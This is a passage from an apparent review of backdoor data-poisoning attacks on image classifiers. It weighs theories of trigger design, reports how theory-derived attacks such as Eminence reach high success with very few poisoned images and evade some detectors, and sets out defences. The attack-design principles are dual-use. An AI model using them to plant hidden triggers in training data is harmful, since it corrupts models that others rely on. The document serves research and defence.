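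One disagreement about trigger strength is harder to resolve. According to Flynn and colleagues, an attacker with fewer poisoned images needs a stronger training trigger to reach the peak. But when Hayase and Oh optimised poisoned images, the training trigger became fainter as the number of images fell. Their explanation is that a few poisoned images can't match every test image well. Suppose a test image has a score of −1 and the cosine between p and a is only 0.2. If the trigger is equally strong in training and testing, the score rises by only 0.4 and stays below zero. Training at a third of the test strength raises the score by 1.2, which brings it above zero. This problem doesn't arise in Flynn and colleagues' linear model, because the trigger has the same effect on every image. Varying the number of poisoned images and the training strength together in one network would show which effect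 is larger.

Theories based on variance predict that fine pixel patterns work better, while the claim that networks learn low frequencies first seems to imply that coarse ones do. The conflict is partly one of terminology, because "frequency" in that claim often refers to the network's output and not to the image. It is harder to explain why the pattern Yang and colleagues computed from the real covariance matrix of CIFAR-10 did far worse than their simple checkerboard. Wang and colleagues allow their input to be a representation instead of an image, and Hayase and Oh's formula works in the kernel's feature space. Variance measured in these spaces might predict the ASR better than variance in pixels, though no experiment described here tests this.

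Theories also differ on whether a trigger should resemble the target class. Narcissus uses a trigger that does, while Yu and colleagues' error bound supports using one that lowers a clean model's confidence in that class. In a clean-label attack, a model already partly associates a similar trigger with the class, but the similarity leaves less error to drive learning. Which effect matters more can depend on how hard the poisoned images are to classify. Yu and colleagues' condition is sufficient for their bound but not necessary, so the success of Narcissus doesn't contradict it. In a dirty-label attack, the object doesn't match the label, so the error stays large unless the trigger is strong enough to outweigh the object even in a clean model.

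### Has theory guided the design of attacks?

BadNets, Blended, SIG and WaNet predate most of the theories that explain them, so their success is weak evidence that those theories can predict anything. Attacks that researchers derived from a theory are a better test of it.

#### Choosing the poisoned images

Hayase and Oh used the kernel to design the poisoned images and left the test trigger unchanged. They predicted the ASR that a given set of poisoned images would produce in a kernel model, then adjusted the images to raise it. Their goal was to make a network trained on about 8,000 clean images, plus the poisoned ones, classify trucks with faint stripes as deer. The baseline used randomly chosen truck images with the full trigger and the label "deer".

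| Poisoned images | Designed images, kernel model | Designed images, real network | Random images, real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

It took 300 random images to reach 89.3%, so the design cut the number of poisoned images by about nine tenths. The choice of starting images doesn't explain the gain by itself, because without the later adjustment, ten selected images reached only 16.2%, slightly less than ten random ones.

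For the attack to work well, the kernel had to come from a network already trained on clean data. The attack success rate was 11.3% with the kernel of an untrained network and 23.1% with the infinite-width kernel, about the same as for random images. So the mathematics of the lazy regime was useful only when the kernel contained features a real network had learned.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the fainter training trigger alone. Random trucks with weaker stripes would have been a simple control. The attacker in the main test also knew all the training data. In a separate test with ten images, the ASR fell from 96.3% to 73.4% when the attacker knew only a quarter of the data, although the 96.3% is oddly far above the 72.1% in the table. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of training images, so the method isn't yet practical for large datasets.

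#### Aiming for the gap between classes

In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that few clean images have representations halfway between two classes, so relabelling a handful of images there should move the decision boundary a long way with little loss of clean accuracy. Their attack, Eminence, searches for one faint pattern that gives images of every class nearly the same representation in a substitute network. They argue that this shared representation lies in the sparse region between classes.

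With 0.01% of CIFAR-10's training set poisoned (five images), Eminence reached an attack success rate of 99.0%. The next best attack, Narcissus, reached 39.1%. Narcissus needs an estimated 0.05% to pass 90%, about five times as much poisoned data as Eminence used.

The gain is large, but the theory may not explain it. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poisoned images k, but their upper bound on that chance can't be lower than e^(−k/8). For five images this is 54%, so the theorem guarantees an ASR of 46% at best, and guaranteeing 99% would take at least 37 images. The proof also assumes that each poisoned image, on average, pushes the decision boundary in the direction the attacker wants.

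The search only pulls the representations of triggered images together, so a tight cluster in the middle of one class would meet its objective as well as one in the sparse region. The proof that the cluster lies between classes assumes that its centre is balanced between them. The ablations vary the strength of the trigger and the amount of data available to the attacker, but not the position of the cluster. Consistency alone could therefore explain the result, without the boundary playing a role, because when triggered images all have nearly the same representation, the network has only one small region to relabel.

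This would also explain why correct labels hardly weaken the attack. The clean-label version reached 94% to 100% success on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. If the trigger largely replaces the object's representation, the network can no longer predict the label from the object and has to use the trigger.

Clean accuracy changed little on CIFAR-10, but convolutional networks lost 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet, where poisoning 0.01% of the training set means poisoning ten images. The theory predicts a loss proportional to the poison fraction, so the drop seems more likely to come from a difference in training between the clean and poisoned models than from the ten images.

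#### What a designer can take from this

Yu and colleagues give clearer evidence that theory can guide design, because they tested the parts of their trigger separately. Neither part worked well alone, but the combination did. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard is another success, since they derived the pattern before testing it, although its contrast score did not rank the alternatives correctly.

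A backdoor attack works better when the trigger's effect is consistent, when it uses a direction that clean data do not use, and when the poisoned images lack content that already predicts the label. Each of these choices has a drawback. A consistent effect can make poisoned images cluster. Fine patterns in unused directions may not survive blurring or compression. Anyone who checks the labels can see that they are false, as with Hayase and Oh's images, which are still recognisable trucks labelled "deer". A faint training trigger is harder to find in the dataset but can make the backdoor easier to find in the trained model.

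### What the same principles offer a defender

#### Where to look

A trigger of a given strength does the most damage along the directions in which clean images vary least, so a defender can begin an audit with those directions. With some clean images, the defender can compute them and measure how far a small change along each one moves the model's output towards a single class. Clean models may also be sensitive to these changes, because their training data hardly constrain them in these directions, so the defender needs clean models for comparison. The audit would probably miss WaNet, whose average pixel change is close to zero.

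A defender can also look for triggers in the directions where the model is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *AEVA* (2021) studies how to detect backdoors in models that a defender can query but not inspect. It proves that, for linear models trained with the squared loss, the part of an adversarial perturbation outside the trigger's pixels becomes negligible as the number of poisoned images grows without limit. This justifies searching for perturbations concentrated in a few pixels. But in that limit poisoned images far outnumber clean ones, whereas a careful attacker uses very few. The search is also poorly suited to triggers that cover the whole image, because they aren't confined to a few pixels.

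Curvature can reveal a trigger too, though often only after the attack works. Granziol's penalty on steep changes in the loss made the trigger much easier to recognise in some runs. When a fixed 2% of the images outside the target class were poisoned, the best overlap between the trigger and a high-curvature pattern (where 1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.38 without the penalty to 0.95 with it. At 1%, it rose from 0.50 to 0.94. A defender who can retrain a suspicious model might use the penalty to expose a backdoor as well as to weaken it.

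A trigger with a consistent effect makes the network's representations of different images more similar. In Granziol's CIFAR-10 network, adding the trigger reduced the spread of representations within each of the nine other classes by between 10% and 60%. It also moved the representations of images from different classes close together. A group of images with varied content but unusually similar representations therefore deserves inspection. The same idea might work against Eminence, which is designed to produce this similarity, but two of the three input detectors that Feng and colleagues tried typically caught fewer than 10% of its triggered images. The third, Scale-Up, caught more, which they attribute to its aggressive settings.

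Labels can also guide inspection. A trusted model can flag images whose content contradicts their label, which helps detect dirty-label attacks. For clean-label attacks, the better images to inspect are correctly labelled ones that are hard to classify, since poisoning these works best. Ordinary datasets contain many such images, so difficulty only helps a defender decide what to examine first.

#### Why linear estimates are too optimistic

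An audit based on a linear model can overestimate how strong a trigger has to be, and therefore how detectable. Seddik and Seddik calculate the ratio of the trigger strength needed with a linear classifier to the strength needed with a learned feature. This ratio scales as π^(−1/4), where π is the poisoned share of the source class, so dividing π by 10,000 multiplies the ratio by ten. In their example with a trigger of strength 5, the classifier with the learned feature exceeds an attack success rate of 50% at roughly a tenth of the poison fraction the linear classifier needs.

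A rough calculation shows how this could mislead a defender. Suppose the defender measures each image's distance from its class average, in standard deviations of the clean images, and flags the most distant images. For Gaussian data with 3,072 dimensions, a clean image's squared distance averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78.

In the earlier example with 1% of the source class poisoned, a linear classifier needs a trigger of strength 25 for an ASR of 90%. This adds 625 to the squared distance, or eight standard deviations, so the defender would catch nearly every poisoned image. With the learned feature, a strength of about 7.7 is enough. This adds only about 60, less than one standard deviation, so most poisoned images would pass as clean. An audit that seems safe under the linear estimate could therefore miss the attack almost completely.

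Models with fixed features can also overestimate the ASR. Hayase and Oh's kernel model predicted an ASR of 85.2% from a single poisoned image, but the real network reached 11.0%. They had optimised the image against the kernel, so it was likely to be less effective on a network. Defenders should use such calculations to identify possible weaknesses and measure the ASR on the actual architecture.

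#### What regularisation and augmentation change

Regularisation makes faint triggers harder for the model to learn. A fainter trigger is a shorter vector, so the model's score needs a steeper slope to change by the same amount, and halving the vector's length quadruples the minimum squared slope. This suggests that penalising steep slopes should push attackers towards stronger triggers, which are easier to detect, but do little against a large visible patch.

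Granziol's explanation of the penalty is less convincing. He treats it as an increase in ℓ, the distance over which images count as similar in a kernel model, and concludes that this makes triggers harder to conceal. In his formulas, however, a larger ℓ makes the poisoned examples more influential at a triggered image and lowers the curvature there, which should make a trigger easier to conceal. His proof that the penalty reduces the model's capacity to fit its data is a better explanation and also accounts for the penalty's drawback. With the strongest penalty, the ASR was 6.6% after the shorter training run but 70.7% after the longer one, so a defender has to retest the model after any further training.

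In these experiments, augmentation combined with the penalty forced the attacker to poison far more images, but augmentation alone was not an effective defence. Random crops make some triggers less consistent, but they hardly affect a checkerboard and strengthened Turner and colleagues' four-corner patch. Blurring is also limited, because an attacker can switch to a coarser pattern. A defender should therefore choose transformations that disrupt several kinds of trigger, and measure the ASR of attacks designed with those transformations in mind.
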